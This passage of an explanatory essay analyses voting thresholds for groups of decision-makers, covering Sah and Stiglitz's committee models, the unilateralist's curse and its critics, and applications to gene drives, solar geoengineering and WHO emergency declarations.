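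In a 1985 draft, Sah and Stiglitz also let the units choose how cautious to be. Units in a polyarchy set a higher bar because nobody will recheck their approvals and others have already rejected some of the projects they see. In one example, this caution made the polyarchy the better system when most projects were bad.

### Five bodies and five possible rules

Most real bodies can choose a rule between these extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied committees of n members that act if at least k approve. If members judge independently and each approves with probability p, the committee acts with probability

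Σ (n choose j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding up over every j from k to n.

Take five independent bodies, each of which wrongly favours a harmful act with probability 0.1 and rightly favours a needed act with probability 0.9.

| Approvals needed to act | Objections needed to block | Chance that a harmful act happens | Chance that a needed act happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one may act) | 5 | 0.41 | 0.99999 |
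| 2 | 4 | 0.081 | 0.9995 |
| 3 (majority) | 3 | 0.0086 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.92 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.59 |

If any one of five fairly reliable bodies can act alone, a harmful act happens 41 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates that danger but blocks four in ten needed acts. Majority rule does well on both counts, but its 0.86 per cent chance of allowing a harmful act is still far too high if that act would end civilisation.

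### How the cost of each mistake sets the threshold

The best rule depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. In this example, each approval multiplies the odds that the act is needed by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), and each refusal divides them by nine. If the act seemed equally likely to be needed or harmful before the vote, a vote of three to two gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is needed. Four to one gives 729 to 1, and five to zero gives 59,049 to 1.

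The group should act when those odds are higher than the harm of a wrong action divided by the harm of a wrong inaction. A majority is enough if a wrong action is at most nine times as bad as a wrong inaction. Between nine and 729 times, the group should require four approvals, and above that all five. Conversely, a single approval should be enough only if a wrong inaction is at least 729 times as bad as a wrong action.

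These are wide ranges, so majority rule suits reliable judges in many situations. Sah and Stiglitz found that, when members are equally prone to both kinds of error, the best rule moves further from majority as their judgement gets worse, which matters for dangers nobody has experienced. If each of the five bodies were right only 60 per cent of the time, unanimity would be the best rule once a wrong action was 3.4 times as bad as a wrong inaction. Above about 7.6 times, even a unanimous vote would not justify acting.

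### When the bodies share their mistakes

If all five bodies always made the same mistakes, they would in effect be a single body. A harmful act would happen with probability 0.1 and a needed one with probability 0.9, whatever the rule.

A partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose that half of the time all five follow one briefing, which is wrong in one case out of ten, and otherwise they judge independently as before. A harmful act now happens 5.4 per cent of the time under majority rule and 5 per cent under unanimity. Requiring everyone's consent adds almost no protection, because all five share nearly all of the remaining mistakes. It still blocks more needed acts, which happen only 75 per cent of the time under unanimity, compared with 95 per cent under majority rule. A unanimous vote is also much weaker evidence that the act is needed, with odds of about 15 to 1 instead of 59,049 to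 1.

The effect of varied worldviews therefore depends on the decision rule. Their main expected benefit is that they make people's errors more independent. Under majority rule, going from identical errors to independent ones cuts the chance of a harmful act from 0.1 to 0.0086. If any one body may act alone, the same change raises that chance to 0.41, because each of the five bodies can now make the mistake separately. If all five must agree, it cuts the chance of a needed act from 0.9 to 0.59. A government that adds varied members to a body without looking at its decision rule could easily make the body's decisions worse.

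### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, where there were hardly any. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought a few could do little harm, and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants became the country's most reviled pest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate how, when many people can each take a step that affects everyone, the person who takes it tends to be the one who most overestimates its value.

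They compare this to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the item. In their model, each actor wants what is best for everyone and estimates the value of a project with some random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project is harmful, and estimates typically miss by 1 in either direction. One actor has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the project for a good one. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about half with four actors and 97 per cent with twenty. The project goes ahead if the highest estimate is positive, even though none of the actors is selfish or biased and their average estimate may be very accurate.

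The curse also applies to vetoes. If the project is worth +1 and any of twenty actors can veto it, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. They also mention the UN Security Council, though they accept that some vetoes there reflect national interests rather than mistakes about the common good.

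Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to become less willing to act, or to block, on their own judgement. They suggest three ways to follow it:

- The actors can share their evidence and arguments. This is often slow, and it may be impossible if the dispute is about whether to reveal dangerous information.
- Each actor can demand a better case before going ahead, as units in a polyarchy do. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed if its estimate is above zero, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above 1. They do not need to talk to each other, but they do need to know roughly how many others could act.
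- Actors can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, because only one person's errors would then count. A majority vote does better, since it also cancels out some of those errors.

Limiting the vote to those able to carry out the project would exclude anyone who thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the means, as well as people who would suffer the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues do not settle who should vote, which is a serious gap in their proposal because the composition of the electorate could easily determine the result.

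### When the lone dissenter is right

Deferring to the group can silence someone who has seen what the others have missed. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done more good than harm in the past, because mavericks have often been responsible for progress. Hornbein (2020) goes much further in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, arguing that loyalty, punishment and the desire to fit in already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress even more.

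Two of Hornbein's examples support a narrower conclusion. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic disinfect their hands, although most of the profession rejected the idea. If he had been wrong, one clinic would have wasted some time and chlorine, and it could have stopped at any point. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a false alarm. He refused to help start something irreversible, so his case is a good argument for giving several people the power to stop a nuclear launch, but not for letting more people start one.

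A commenter on Hornbein's post raises a different problem. If 90 per cent of people take their opinion from one authority, its view will count as the majority's, even when the other 10 per cent have each independently reached the opposite view. If the authority is wrong, deferring to the majority protects the mistake. As with the common briefing, a vote cannot solve this problem. The commenter proposes that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Bostrom and colleagues had already suggested something similar, but it is difficult to do, because people who expect to comply may stop forming their own views.

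Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later stages of testing are meant to catch such dangers. The curse matters most where such checks are missing, and Armstrong expects them to be missing for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and very rare disasters. One example is research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on ordinary scientific reviews that were not designed for a risk of that size and were often done by people with priorities similar to their own.

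### Releasing a technology that nobody can recall

A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Scientists could use one to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, but the change might spread across borders through a whole species and do unforeseen damage. If a wrong release were 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and the release seemed as likely to be harmful as needed, the five bodies in the earlier example should require a unanimous vote to approve it.

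Repeated proposals strengthen the case for a high threshold, because a refused release can be proposed again and a release cannot be reversed. If the five bodies considered the same harmful release every year for fifty years, and judged it afresh each time, there would be a 35 per cent chance that a majority approved it at least once. Requiring four approvals would reduce that chance to about 2 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because real bodies would repeat many of their earlier judgements, but new members and new arguments do lead bodies to reconsider.

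A high threshold can do harm. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and a veto that lasted decades could lead to more deaths than the release would have risked. A temporary halt does much less harm. In mid-1974 a large group of American biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines, and the research went ahead under them. Blocking for some months to learn more needs less justification than blocking permanently, so a body might let two members impose a pause but require more to renew it.

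### Starting solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight, most likely with particles that aircraft release high in the atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had the same effect, lowering temperatures by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites a rough cost of eight billion dollars a year, which many countries could afford. He calls this a "free-driver" problem because, if nobody can easily reverse the cooling, the country that wants the most of it decides for everyone.

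Weitzman proposes a vote with different thresholds for more cooling and for less. Each country in his model has a preferred amount of cooling, and he suggests that an excess should count as three times as bad as an equal shortfall. A slight increase then does three units of harm to each person who already has enough cooling and one unit of good to each person who wants more, so it is worthwhile only if people who want more outnumber the rest by over three to one. An increase should therefore need three quarters of the votes, weighted by population, and a decrease only one quarter. If too much cooling were four times as bad as too little, the thresholds would be four fifths and one fifth.

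This is the clearest attempt to derive a voting rule from the harm each error would do. Unlike the model of the curse, it allows for countries that disagree because they want different climates, not only because some are mistaken about what is best. But it assumes that the harm from the two errors has the same three-to-one ratio for every country, and Weitzman calls the proposal naive, since few international votes are binding. The low threshold for reducing the cooling may also be dangerous. If particles had been masking decades of warming, a sudden stop would bring much of that warming back within a few years. Perhaps a quarter of the votes should be enough to start a gradual reduction, but not an abrupt one.

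It is uncertain how many actors could do this alone in practice. Armstrong thinks most cities could afford it but doubts that one would go ahead if the rest of the world objected. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. But four well-meaning governments would be enough to make the curse serious, and governments may not be well-meaning. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage. Sharing evidence would do little to restrain a government with that motive, so a threshold would need penalties to enforce it.

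The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) describes research that interprets the precautionary principle in international law as weighing against any use of solar geoengineering. In effect, no number of votes could authorise it. That would be reasonable if the harm were potentially unlimited, or if everyone's judgement were very poor, but doing nothing also has risks. According to Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management*, the UN Environment Programme forecasts that warming could peak between 2.2 and 3.6 °C this century. A temporary ban on use, with further research and a review date, would allow the decision to change if the evidence did.

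Present arrangements are almost the reverse of what the harm from mistakes would suggest. Joint decisions to cut emissions need nearly everyone's consent. The UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 ended without its main decision because the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. But one determined country might be able to start cooling the planet without asking anyone. *Who decides?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, notes that there is still no agreement on who would make that decision.

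### Declaring a health emergency

An emergency declaration can also do harm, by disrupting trade and travel or by making people less likely to believe the next one. But WHO can end a declaration, and most of the damage from a false alarm stops soon afterwards, whereas an epidemic that isn't caught early may be impossible to contain. The threshold for declaring an emergency should therefore be low. If one alert in five were a real emergency, and missing it were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the five bodies should declare an emergency when only two of them favour it, but not on a single vote, because most alerts are false.

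The same reasoning applies to the 2022 mpox decision. The committee voted nine to six against declaring an emergency. On the assumptions used earlier for Condorcet's theorem, that left a 23 per cent chance that the emergency was real. Declaring it was then the better choice if missing a real emergency would do more than 3.4 times as much harm as a needless declaration. Since the members' judgements were probably not independent, an even smaller ratio would have been enough. Tedros could therefore have agreed with the majority that there was probably no emergency and still been right to overrule it.

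At WHO, however, only the Director-General can convene the committee and declare an emergency, so nobody else can step in if the Director-General hesitates. Five independent decision-makers, any of whom could act, would almost never miss a real emergency. WHO could get part of that benefit by letting either the Director-General or a substantial minority of the committee declare an emergency. This would cause more false alarms, but they would be short if declarations lapsed after a few weeks unless a majority renewed them.

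### Many advisers with few or many vetoes

None of these thresholds limits how many people may give advice. An emergency committee could consult fifty specialists, patients' groups and local officials and still leave the declaration to one person. A gene-drive panel could consult just as widely and give a veto to every country where the insects might spread. Weitzman wants commissions with public participation to advise on geoengineering, but treats them separately from the vote because advice alone does not determine who makes the final decision.

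Advisers can also lose influence when they have no vote. In two ARIA-funded studies of negotiations over climate cooling, politics and strategic competition tended to drive the talks, and scientific experts were often overlooked. Governments could guard against this by requiring decision-makers to publish the advice before they vote and to explain any departure from it. This would give advisers some influence without letting any one of them block a decision.

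If new members get votes, they need not each get a veto. Sah and Stiglitz show that when a committee grows, the number of approvals it requires should rise, but by less than the number of new members. For the bodies in the example that are right nine times in ten, four approvals out of five are as strong a signal as nine out of fifteen, because both leave three more approvals than refusals. A body that tripled its membership could therefore be as cautious with a threshold of 60 per cent as it was with 80 per cent, if the newcomers were as competent as the original members and equally independent. If all fifteen had to agree, they would approve a needed act only 21 per cent of the time.

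The order in which people vote also matters in an emergency. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a chain of approvals, in which each level waits for the one below, takes longer than a committee whose members all judge at once. Simultaneous voting also prevents members from copying earlier votes.

Governments will find it easiest to agree on a threshold before they know which decisions it will affect. Weitzman suggests settling the one for geoengineering well before anyone is ready to deploy it, while countries are still unsure whether they will want more cooling or less. Once a country is suffering from severe heat and has the aircraft ready, it will judge any proposed threshold by whether that threshold would let it win the vote.
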